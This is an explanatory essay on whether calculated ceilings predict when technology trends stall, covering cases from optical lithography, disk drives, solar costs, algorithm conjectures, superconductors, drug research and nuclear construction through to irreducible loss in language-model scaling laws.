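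Henderson concludes that any forecast of a technology's limits based on the logic of the product itself is likely to be "fundamentally misleading". That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a single case in which every improvement in resolution came through a term in the formula. The experts wrongly assumed that two of the formula's three inputs would barely change, although those inputs depended on lens makers, resist suppliers and chipmakers.

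Henderson also points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on time, the limit would have looked correct. Historians could have attributed the end of optical lithography to the wavelength of light, and nobody would have found out how much further the technology could go.

### When belief in a limit causes the plateau

Something similar happened in disk drives, according to Clayton Christensen's 1992 study *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. Early drives wrote data with heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, on disks coated with iron oxide. Manufacturers had to grind each ferrite head to shape, which made it hard to keep shrinking the heads and the bits they recorded. The alternative was the thin-film head, which manufacturers build up in layers with the photographic methods used to make chips.

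IBM left ferrite-oxide technology at about 3.5 million bits per square inch. Hitachi and Fujitsu stayed with it and reached 27 and 30 million, about eight times IBM's density. The physics was the same for all three companies, so IBM had not reached the technology's ceiling.

Christensen found that component technologies levelled off at different points in different companies. He argued that progress may stall because people forecast that a technology is maturing, rather than the other way round. Managers who expect a limit move their engineers to the next technology. The old one then stops improving because few people are working on it, which seems to confirm the forecast.

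The densities are strong evidence that IBM stopped well short of a physical limit, but weaker evidence that it did so because of a mistaken belief. IBM's managers may have known that ferrite heads could improve further and still have thought that thin-film heads were a better use of their engineers' time. Christensen found that companies that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that extended the old technology, but IBM could not have known this in advance.

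A plateau is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much work went into the technology, which is why Foster's S-curve has effort on its horizontal axis. In lithography, a similar belief in a limit led to heavy spending on X-rays and electron beams, but Nikon, Canon and their customers kept improving optical machines, so there was no plateau. A mistaken belief in a limit can stall a whole industry only if nearly every company acts on it.

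### Assumed minimum costs for solar power

Many climate policy models include floor costs, below which the cost of a technology can never fall. These limits have weaker support than the lithography limit had, since most of them probably came from the modellers' own judgement.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects floor costs for solar power systems that modellers reported between 1997 and 2020. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Modellers then lowered the floors in later versions of the same models, again with little explanation of how they chose the values.

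Modellers add cost floors to keep a model from switching to a fast-improving technology implausibly quickly. This can happen when a model searches for the cheapest energy system and assumes Wright's law, as many do. Under Wright's law, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles.

A floor can also slow the projected decline long before the cost reaches it, because modellers often make the cost approach the floor gradually. Suppose a solar system costs $100 and gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. Without a floor, its projected cost after three doublings is about $51. If the modeller sets a floor of $50 and applies the 20% only to the part of the cost above it, the projected cost is about $76.

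Way and colleagues think that such constraints are an important reason why past projections were wrong. They examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and no projection was as high as 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. Projections of battery costs also tended to be too high, but Way and colleagues' examples of costs falling below a supposed floor are all for solar power.

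Some modellers based their minimum cost for solar power on the cost of the power conditioner, the electronics that make a panel's output usable. Way and colleagues reply that these devices are similar to inverters, which have become cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. The modellers had treated one component as fixed, as the lithography experts had done with the lens.

Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for floor costs and do not use them in their forecasts. They accept that a floor may be justified for biomass, because farmers can grow food on the same land and will not sell energy crops for less than the food would earn. Electricity from a coal plant also has to cost at least as much as the coal. In both cases a forecaster can identify what sets the floor and check whether it is changing.

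The success of forecasts without cost floors does not mean that most technologies will get cheaper. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority have stayed roughly constant, and that nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar power belongs to a small group with a long record of falling costs.

### Proved and conjectured limits on algorithms

Mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a problem. For example, a program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Like the Carnot bound, this limit is certain under its assumptions, but it does not apply to programs that use other information, such as the digits of the numbers they are sorting.

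For many problems, nobody has a proof that covers every possible algorithm, so computer scientists rely on conjectures. Two of the most important concerned these problems:

- 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps.
- All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps.

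Decades of work had produced faster methods, but none had lowered the exponents 2 and 3. Researchers therefore adopted the hypotheses that nobody could lower them. They also showed, for many other problems, that a much faster method would make one of the hypotheses false, and treated this as evidence that those problems were hard.

Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the central algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

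Earlier work had shown how to turn both problems into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only a small share of the entries in the product matter. Fast multiplication methods waste effort by calculating every entry, but calculating each needed entry separately also takes too long. Many researchers thought that no method could do better. The new algorithm follows a fast multiplication method from 1982 but skips the steps that none of the needed entries use. The belief in a limit had not stopped Alman and Vassilevska Williams from trying similar approaches earlier, but they failed because they had started from less suitable multiplication methods.

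The new result does not contradict any proved limit. Mathematicians had proved that 3SUM takes on the order of n² tests if each test can involve only three of the numbers. They had also proved that finding shortest paths takes about n³ operations if an algorithm can only add numbers and pick the smaller of two. The new algorithms also multiply numbers, so these proofs do not cover them. In 2019 researchers had already found a sign that the restriction on 3SUM was too narrow. They showed that little more than n tests are enough if each test can involve six numbers, although choosing the right tests may take a long time.

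Passing these limits has so far brought almost no practical gain. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008. That saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to halve them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constant factors "enormous" and say the algorithms may be impractical in their current form.

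An algorithm for all-pairs shortest paths has to write down about n² distances, so it needs at least about n² steps. For a million points, that minimum is a million times lower than the n³ steps of the textbook algorithm. The conjecture was that the exponent could not be reduced below 3. The new exponent is lower, but only by 0.05% of the distance from 3 to 2. The true limit could be anywhere between 2 and the new exponent.

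Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect later work to improve the exponents, and they left out some slightly faster but much more complicated algorithms. Later the same month, Karingula and Lovett published *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), which gives weaker exponents that they did not try to optimise. Matrix multiplication shows how progress might continue. Volker Strassen lowered its exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers have brought it below 2.372, but the methods with the lowest exponents are too cumbersome to use in practice.

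A mistaken limit can also affect many forecasts at once. Programmers can turn many other problems into one of these two, so a single new algorithm also produced faster methods for comparing tree-shaped data, finding the best subset of items to pack and dozens of other tasks. The limits on those tasks all depended on the same assumption, although they had seemed separate. For some problems, such as finding three points on a line, the only known conversion is from one of these two problems, not into it. They have no faster method yet, but the two hypotheses are no longer a reason to think them hard. Some other well-known conjectures, including one about how fast a computer can solve logic puzzles, are not affected.

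### The case for physical limits

None of these cases broke a law of physics. Light still follows the resolution formula, IBM's density figure was the company's own stopping point, the solar floors were guesses, and the hypotheses about algorithms were unproved. A defender of physical limits could therefore say that the cases discredit only careless estimates of those limits.

Some physical limits have held, such as the Carnot bound, which no heat engine has ever passed. But the number a forecaster needs usually depends on the design as well as on physical law. The maximum efficiency of steam plants, for example, rose as engineers learned to use hotter steam. Even the Landauer limit covers only operations that erase information, which reversible computing tries to avoid.

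We also can't tell from these cases how often calculated limits fail. Henderson and Christensen wrote about limits that engineers had passed, and such surprises attract more attention than limits that held. All of these limits were set too low, because nobody can pass a limit that is set too high. When a limit is set too high, the technology stalls far below it, as when processor clock speeds stopped rising long before transistors reached the size of an atom.

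### Questions to ask about a limit

These cases suggest several ways to find out whether a limit is conditional.

- Which of the numbers describe current practice? A forecaster can replace each of them with the most extreme value that physics allows and calculate the limit again. For lithography around 1980, this makes the limit 24 times finer. For the coal plant that Gülen analysed, using the flame temperature instead of the steam temperature raises the ceiling by a factor of only 1.3.
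- Who controls those numbers? The lithography limit moved because of lens makers, resist suppliers and chipmakers. Specialists in aligners were not necessarily the best people to judge what those groups could achieve.
- Has anyone already done better? Hitachi and Fujitsu showed that IBM's stopping point was not a ceiling. Laboratory results can also give early warning, as when researchers reached a k₁ of 0.5 while factories were still at 0.8.
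- Have experts revised the limit before? The supposed limits on lithography and solar costs moved repeatedly in the same direction. That is a reason to expect the next estimate to be too pessimistic as well.
- Are people still trying to improve the technology? If most of its engineers have left, a plateau is poor evidence of a limit.
- If there is a proof, which methods does it cover? The proved limit for 3SUM applied to tests on three numbers at a time and disappeared when a test could involve six.
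- How much would passing the limit be worth? Better lenses and resists made the finest printable line six times narrower, whereas the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% on a million numbers before counting the constant factors. A forecaster of computing speed who had wrongly trusted the 3SUM hypothesis would have lost almost nothing by it so far.

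## Stalls with no known ceiling, and what a ceiling adds to a forecast

Some trends also stall even though nobody has calculated a limit for them. If this happens often, a forecaster who finds no limit nearby cannot assume the trend will continue.

### The AI Impacts survey

The 18 plateaus in the survey by AI Impacts lasted from 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. The survey's eleven series, which range from the pulling power of locomotives to the longest bridge span, also contain 23 periods of progress, which averaged 20 years. By these figures, the technologies spent about 45% of the time on plateaus.

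AI Impacts picked out the plateaus by eye, so the count depends on judgement. In two of the 18, the record energy of particle accelerators kept rising, but more slowly.

At least 14 of the 18 plateaus in this collection ended within the years the data cover, so most of its stalls were temporary. But eight of the eleven series come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which mainly examined technologies where a sudden jump seemed likely. A jump ends a plateau, so the collection probably overstates how often progress resumes.

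AI Impacts lists six possible causes of a plateau:

- The technology reaches a physical limit, such as the Carnot bound.
- Engineers bring a basic design to its best form, and progress waits for a new design.
- The system that uses the technology cannot grow any larger.
- Prices change, as when cheap fuel makes an efficient tractor less valuable.
- Researchers move to other work, as many did during the Second World War.
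- Governments introduce new rules.

The survey does not match these causes to particular plateaus, but the dates give some clues. In 1944, six of the nine series with data for that year were on a plateau. The war explains this cluster better than six separate physical limits would. But the war cannot explain why tractor efficiency stayed flat until 1970, or why bridge spans did not grow between 1937 and 1982.

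### Record superconducting temperatures

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, which is 4.2 K for mercury, the first one discovered. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record for the highest such temperature then rose by about 0.4 K a year and was still below 30 K at the start of 1986. A new class of copper-based ceramics, the cuprates, raised it to 35 K that year, 93 K in 1987 and above 130 K by 1993.

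The survey dates the plateau from 1988 to 2015, but it compares records set at different pressures. The earlier cuprate records were set at ordinary pressure, while the compound of hydrogen and sulphur that ended the plateau reaches 203 K only at 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. A mercury-based cuprate had already reached 164 K at 31 gigapascals, so the record across all pressures was not flat for the whole 27 years.

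The record temperature for superconductivity at any pressure has risen quickly since 2015. Hydrogen-rich compounds reached about 250 K, and then *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reported a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen that superconducts at up to 298 K (25 °C) under about 260 gigapascals of pressure.

The stall lasted longer at ordinary pressure. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, March 2026) reports that the record stood at 133 K for more than 30 years, until researchers in Houston reached 151 K. They compressed a mercury-based cuprate, cooled it to 4.2 K and released the pressure suddenly. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* explains that the atoms had no time to return to their normal arrangement, and that small defects seem to hold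 the new one in place. The material lasts at least three days at 77 K but degrades above 200 K.

The wait was long partly because researchers did not know which materials to make. Song and colleagues say that progress with hydrogen compounds was slow for decades until computers could predict stable crystal structures. Their team had predicted the lanthanum–scandium compound before making it.

Physicists have proposed several ceilings for superconducting temperature but have not agreed on one. In the 1960s and 1970s, many expected a maximum of 30–40 K for conventional superconductors, in which vibrating atoms bind electrons into pairs (Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025, *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*). One of the best materials of the time worked up to 21.8 K, so a forecaster who put the ceiling at 30 K would have calculated headroom of a factor of only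 1.4. The cuprates, which are unconventional superconductors, passed 30 K in 1986 and 90 K a year later.

The old ceiling applied only under certain conditions. The record for conventional materials at ordinary pressure is still only 39 K, but conventional hydrogen compounds at high pressure have reached several times that temperature.

Newer estimates start from how fast atoms can vibrate, because faster vibrations allow a higher superconducting temperature. Light atoms vibrate fastest, and hydrogen is the lightest. *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature* (Trachenko, Monserrat and Hutcheon, 2024) uses this argument and the constants of physics to put the limit between 100 and 1,000 K. Gao and colleagues report that recent estimates of this kind agree on 300–600 K at ordinary pressure.

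Gao and colleagues think real conventional materials will stay well below that. A high superconducting temperature requires fast vibrations and a strong link between the vibrations and the electrons, but slow vibrations strengthen that link most. In calculations for more than 20,000 metals, the relevant average frequency rarely exceeded 1,800 K (physicists often express frequencies as temperatures). A metal with that frequency and a strong link would have a superconducting temperature of 260 K, but none of the metals came close to having both. The two best candidates reached 83–116 K, depending on the compound and the method of calculation. Both are unstable, and nobody has made either.

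Even these limits may not be fundamental. In *Heuristic bounds on superconductivity and how to exceed them*, Hofmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) examined three proposed bounds, each a multiple of some measurable property of the material. For each bound, they constructed a mathematical model that can exceed it by any amount. The models do not describe known materials, and the bounds may still be useful for real ones.

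The 1993 record of 133 K left headroom of a factor of 2.3 if the ceiling is 300 K and 7.5 if it is 1,000 K. The record also exceeded Gao and colleagues' best candidates, because it was set by an unconventional material. Without an agreed ceiling, a forecaster could not have said whether a ceiling caused the stall.

### New drugs per dollar of research

In drug discovery, research productivity has fallen rather than levelled off. The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues called this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

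Drug approvals held at 20–30 a year until about 2010 while spending kept growing, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Over the same period, DNA sequencing and several other research tools became many times cheaper, so the price of tools cannot explain the decline in approvals per dollar.

Scannell's main explanation is the industry's past successes. When a patent expires, other manufacturers can sell copies of the drug, often at about a tenth of the price. A new drug for the same disease then has to be clearly better than a good, cheap one. Such copies made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now. Companies have therefore moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which animal and laboratory tests poorly predict what will work in patients. They have also given up some productive but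 unacceptable methods, such as experimenting on patients as freely as they did in the 1950s and 1960s.

None of these causes is a physical limit. Scannell says that the number of possible chemical compounds is practically infinite and that many biological targets remain unused. Researchers may be running out of diseases that are easier to treat, but nobody knows how many treatable ones are left, so a forecaster cannot calculate the headroom.

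The decline stopped around 2010 and has been followed by a modest recovery. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports between 37 and 55 approvals in each of the previous four years. Part of the increase comes from genetics, which has made it easier to find treatments for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, so each new drug now tends to help fewer patients.

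Financial returns have recovered less securely. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that the expected annual return on large companies' research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then rose to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. The average cost of developing a drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of more than 80,000 clinical trials, concludes that efficiency has stabilised but not lastingly improved, mainly because so many drugs still fail in late trials.

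### Nuclear construction costs

Nuclear power is another case where the measure got worse. American reactors begun in 1972 cost roughly three times as much per kilowatt to build, after adjusting for inflation, as those begun in 1967. More recently, Georgia Power expected two new reactors at its Vogtle plant to cost about $14 billion and to start operating in 2016 and 2017. They started in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion.

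The usual explanations for rising reactor costs are about how companies build reactors. Regulators changed safety rules during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although costs had started rising years earlier. Builders had to redo finished work, and each delay added interest and wages. When orders stopped, experienced engineers and suppliers left the industry.

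No physical limit keeps American reactor costs this high, since reactors elsewhere have been much cheaper. South Korea's reported costs fell over several decades as it kept building similar reactors, and China builds reactors for a fraction of the American cost. American costs have not returned to their late-1960s level.

### The historical cases compared

The table lists the main historical cases, including trends that continued despite a supposed limit. Headroom is based on the ceiling experts had named at the time, if there was one.

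| Case | Was growth slowing? | Headroom | What stopped it? | Did it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steam plants, 1960 | No | 1.4–2.2 | Boiler metals, breakdowns, weaker demand | Slightly, mostly abroad |
| Chinese rice yields, 1997 | Unclear | 1.1–2.9 | Unclear | Not by 2007 |
| Propeller aircraft speed, 1939 | No | Almost none | Drag on blade tips | Barely; jets took over |
| Airliner speed, 1960s | No | 1.2 to the speed of sound | Drag and fuel costs | Only with Concorde |
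| Processor clock speed, about 2005 | No | About 70 to the size of an atom | Heat | Less than doubled since |
| IBM's ferrite disk drives | Unclear | At least 8 | IBM changed technology | Rivals never stopped |
| Superconductors at ordinary pressure, 1993 | No | Unknown | No better material found | Yes, in 2026 |
| New drugs per research dollar | Falling from 1950 | Unknown | Cheap older drugs, harder diseases | Modestly, after 2010 |
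| American reactor costs | Worsening from the late 1960s | Unknown | Delays, rule changes, lost experience | No |
| 3SUM algorithms | Exponent stuck for decades | None | No better method found | Yes, in 2026, very slightly |
| Superconductors, 1986 | No | 1.4 | Did not stop | – |
| Optical lithography, about 1980 | No | 1.8 | Did not stop | – |
| Solar costs | No | Little, by assumed floors | Did not stop | – |
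| Combined-cycle gas plants | Slow for decades | 1.3 | Has not stopped | – |
| Transistor density | Yes | About 20 in gate length | Has not stopped | – |

Few of these stalls followed a visible slowdown. The efficiency of new steam plant units grew by about 2.7% a year from 1948 to 1963, the same rate at which record efficiency had grown since 1900, and then stopped rising. Growth in transistor density has clearly slowed but has not stalled.

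A nearby ceiling does not distinguish the trends that stalled from those that continued either. Steam plants, propeller aircraft and airliners stalled with a headroom of about 2 or less, but lithography, superconductors in 1986 and gas plants continued with just as little.

### Bayes' rule for a stall

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 20% chance of a stall means odds of 1 to 4. For a forecaster who learns that growth is slowing and that a ceiling is close, the rule is:

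new odds of a stall = earlier odds × A × B

A = P(slowing, if the trend will stall) / P(slowing, if it will continue)

B = P(ceiling close, if the trend slowed and will stall) / P(ceiling close, if it slowed and will continue)

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 trends will stall within ten years and 800 will continue. Growth has already slowed in 120 of the trends that will stall (60%) and 240 of those that will continue (30%). A forecaster who knows only that a trend's growth has slowed should therefore put its chance of stalling at 120 in 360, or 33%.

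Suppose that half of the 120 trends that slowed and will stall are close to a ceiling, but only 10% of the 240 that slowed and will continue are. That leaves 60 trends that will stall and 24 that will continue, so the chance of a stall rises to 60 in 84, or 71%. In the formula, A is 2 and B is 5, and the odds rise from 1:4 to 2.5:1.

The result depends heavily on the 10%. The next table varies that figure and leaves everything else the same.

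| Share close to a ceiling among trends that slowed but continued | Chance of a stall if the ceiling is close | Chance of a stall if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 22% |
| 20% | 56% | 24% |
| 40% | 38% | 29% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |

Closeness to a ceiling is strong evidence of a stall only if it is rare among trends that slowed and then carried on. If 50% of those trends were close to a ceiling, closeness is as common among them as among trends that stalled, so it doesn't change the forecast. Finding no ceiling nearby is weaker evidence in this example. Even in the first row, it lowers the chance of a stall only from 33% to 22%, because half of the stalls happen far from any ceiling.

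A trend's slowing and its closeness to a ceiling also overlap as evidence. On a logistic curve, growth slows because the trend is nearing its ceiling. If that were the only reason trends slowed, every trend that slowed would be near its ceiling and B would be 1. A forecaster who calculated B from all trends, including those that had never slowed, could count much of the same evidence twice.

### Why history does not supply the numbers

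The historical cases are not a random sample. AI Impacts looked for possible jumps, while historians of lithography and disk drives wrote about limits that engineers had passed. If a forecaster calculated B from the comparison table, the answer would mostly reflect which cases writers had found interesting. Trends that slowed for a few years and then recovered determine the bottom half of B, and they are especially easy to miss because there was little to write about.

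It is easier to find a ceiling for a trend after it has stalled, because historians can choose, from many possible limits, the one that best fits the date. For steam plants, the headroom ranges from 1.4 to 2.2 depending on the hot temperature used, and for Chinese rice it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Gao and colleagues calculated their limits for superconductors more than 30 years after the cuprates had levelled off. A fair test would use only ceilings published before the stall.

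Trends that came near a ceiling without slowing would be the most useful cases, because they would show what closeness alone adds to a forecast, but there are few clear examples. Steam plants around 1960 and optical lithography around 1980 were both still improving at their earlier pace when their calculated headroom was less than a factor of 2. Lithography then kept improving, while steam plants stalled for reasons other than the Carnot bound.

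### A latest date and a predicted date

A ceiling can give the latest date at which a trend must end, or it can help predict when the trend will stall. The Carnot bound for steam at 600 °C put the latest end of the steam-plant trend at about 1979. That date was valid as a latest date but 19 years too late as a prediction of the 1960 stall. For clock speeds, the size of an atom gave a date about 29 years after the stall.

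To predict the stall itself, a forecaster needs not only the headroom and the doubling time but also the chance that something else will stop the trend first. As a rough model, suppose this chance is the same every year. Periods of progress in the AI Impacts survey lasted 20 years on average, which corresponds to about 5% a year. If the trend would reach its ceiling in T years, the chance that something else stops it before then is:

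1 − e^(−T/20)

In the model, the chance that a trend stops before it reaches its ceiling is 22% for a ceiling five years away, 61% for one 19 years away and 86% for one 40 years away. Half of all trends stop within 14 years even without a ceiling. A ceiling more than 14 years away therefore does not change the median forecast, although it rules out the longest runs. A ceiling five years away shortens the median from 14 years to five.

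The 5% comes from a small, selected group of technologies, and a real trend may become more or less likely to stop as it ages. A mistake about the ceiling can make the forecast even less accurate. Around 1980, lithography seemed to be about four years from its limit. Under the model, it would have had an 82% chance of reaching that limit and no chance of continuing past about 1984.

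## Irreducible loss as a ceiling for language models

No language model can predict text better than the text's unpredictability allows. This limit follows from a short proof. In 2022, researchers estimated it at 1.69 nats per token for one large collection of text. A forecaster could treat that number as a ceiling and measure how close models have come to it, as an engineer can with the Carnot bound, but the number comes from fitting a curve to the performance of models.

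### Loss and entropy

A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually followed, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 nats when p is 50% and 2.30 nats when p is 10%. Researchers average the loss over a long text. An average of 1.69 nats is equivalent to choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens every time. This number of choices is called the perplexity, so the average loss is also called log-perplexity.

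Suppose that after a certain phrase, writers continue with one word 75% of the time and another word 25% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.56 nats at that point. A model that gives both words 50% averages 0.69, and one that gives them 90% and 10% averages 0.65. In general:

average loss = entropy + divergence

The entropy, 0.56 in this example, depends only on the text. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the average loss cannot be lower than the entropy. For a whole body of text, the limit is the entropy rate, which is the average unpredictability of each new token given all the tokens before it.

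The proof applies only to text that is new to the model. A model can memorise a passage during training and then predict it almost perfectly, so researchers test models on text held out of the training data.

Testing a model on held-out text measures only the sum of the entropy and the divergence. A long passage usually occurs once, with one continuation, so nobody can look up how likely the other continuations were. Testing on more text gives a more precise estimate of the sum, but it doesn't show how much of the sum a better model could remove.

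### The Chinchilla law

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tried to separate the two parts by extrapolation. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if model size and data were both unlimited. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

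The team's largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, so the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which about 0.25 is reducible. Halving the size term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 11.9 times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both terms, and therefore the reducible loss, takes about 91 times the compute.

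In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from a chart in the original paper. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and found that the original paper's margins of error were implausibly narrow. With the new constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.97, almost the same as before, but only 0.16 of it is reducible. Raising the estimated floor by less than 8% therefore cuts the possible improvement by more than a third. Halving the reducible loss would take about 49 times the compute.

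A loss below 1.82 on the same text, divided into tokens the same way, would show that the second estimate is too high. If the original constants are right, reaching such a loss takes roughly 70 times Chinchilla's compute. Even at 91 times, the two formulas predict losses of 1.81 and 1.89, so the disagreement over the floor makes only a small difference to predictions that researchers can test.

### A floor without a date

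The next table uses the original constants to show how the loss approaches the floor. The reducible loss in each row is half that in the row above. Headroom is the loss divided by 1.69.

| Compute compared with Chinchilla | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/91 | 0.12 trillion | 0.49 | 2.18 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.94 | 1.15 |
| 91 | 17 trillion | 0.12 | 1.81 | 1.07 |
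| 8,300 | 200 trillion | 0.06 | 1.75 | 1.04 |
| 760,000 | 2,400 trillion | 0.03 | 1.72 | 1.02 |

Chinchilla's headroom of 1.15 is a fifth of a doubling, less than steam plants had in 1960, when their efficiency stopped improving. But each row of the table takes the same 91-fold increase in compute, so the formula has no point where progress ends. Successive increases of that size lower total loss by 11%, then 6%, then 3%, so progress lacks the nearly exponential start of a logistic curve.

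The usual calculation of a latest date doesn't work here, because total loss has no constant doubling time. Reducible loss does halve at a steady rate if compute grows steadily. If compute grew fourfold a year, each halving would take a little over three years, but the halving could go on forever because reducible loss never reaches zero.

Other limits would stop the trend before loss reached the floor. Models in the last row would still be 0.03 nats above it, and training them would take about eight times the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the usable stock of public human text.

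### What the fitted floor depends on

E is estimated from the same curve that a forecaster would use it to extend, so it has the weaknesses of other fitted ceilings. A different floor with a different exponent can produce nearly the same losses. For example, suppose the original law is exactly right and researchers have results covering a thousandfold range of compute, ending at Chinchilla's. A curve with a floor of 1.5 and a smaller exponent can match the true losses at both ends of the range and miss by less than 0.02 in between. Careful experimenters could detect this gap, but only if they knew the exact form of the true curve. At 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the two curves would differ by about 0.08.

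Newer work has produced many values of E rather than a single better one. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 versions of a web text collection, made by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. The researchers trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters on these versions, tested them on many kinds of text and fitted the law separately each time. All five constants changed with both the training text and the test text.

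The entropy of a test text can't depend on a model's training data. If the fitted E changes with the training data, it must include something besides entropy, such as the mismatch between the training and test text or errors in the fit. Filtered training sets that had a low E on one test text often did not have a low E on another, and the average rank correlation was only 0.34 (1 would mean identical rankings). Ardalani and colleagues plot E on a logarithmic scale that runs down to 10⁻⁴⁵, which suggests that the fitted floor was practically zero in some cases.

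The way a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, does its job also changes the number. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even if the model understands the text equally well. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, use a formula that removes this effect:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

In English, a byte is usually one character. Their tokenizer averages 3.92 bytes per token on general web pages and 2.82 on mathematical ones. A loss of 1.69 nats per token would therefore equal 0.62 bits per byte on general pages and 0.86 on mathematical ones.

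Training may leave some loss that more data would not remove. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, studied contexts where several tokens could plausibly come next. Each training example contains only one of these tokens and pulls the model's probabilities towards it. In a simplified setting with k equally likely continuations, this noise leaves an average excess loss of (k − 1)/(4k) nats. The excess is 0 for k = 1 and 0.125 for k = 2, and it approaches 0.25 as k grows.

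These figures don't apply directly to large models, since developers can reduce the noise by making smaller adjustments late in training. But a curve fitted to finished models could count any remaining noise as part of E, even though that noise comes from the training method. Zucchet and colleagues also found that the number of contexts a model can store falls in proportion to k. Highly ambiguous text therefore needs a larger model for the same accuracy.

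### The entropy of English

A forecaster could avoid these problems by using an estimate of entropy that does not depend on scaling laws. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, made the best-known one in 1951. He asked people to guess the next character in a passage of English, and to keep guessing until they were right. The alphabet had 27 symbols, the letters and a space, so someone with no knowledge of English would face log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of uncertainty per character.

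The number of guesses gives an upper and a lower bound on the entropy. Suppose people get 80% of the letters on the first guess, 10% on the second and 10% on the third. The upper bound is the entropy of these percentages, 0.92 bits. The lower bound, 0.48 bits, comes from assuming that the letters were as close to equally likely as the order of guesses allows. Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when people could see the previous 100 letters. In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the next letter and estimated the entropy at about 1.3 bits.

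The real entropy could be lower than Shannon's lower bound if people don't always guess letters in their true order of likelihood. Both experiments also tested how well people use a passage, and a better predictor might find patterns that people miss.

Dividing 1.69 nats by ln 2 gives 2.44 bits per token, or about 0.61 bits per character if a token averages four characters. This almost equals Shannon's lower bound, but the match is weak support for either number because it depends on the assumed token length. At 4.8 characters per token, the result would be 0.51 bits per character. Shannon's test also left out punctuation, digits and capital letters, and his readers saw far less context than a language model does.

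Models have already gone below 0.6 bits per byte. Badger and Neligeorge report that Llama 3.1 405B reaches 0.54 and DeepSeek V3 reaches 0.55 on excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of varied texts. At four bytes per token, 0.54 is a loss of 1.50 nats per token, which is below the Chinchilla floor of 1.69. This means that 1.69 is not a general limit for language models, but it does not refute the 2022 fit, which was for a different collection of text. The Pile includes computer code, which is more predictable than prose.

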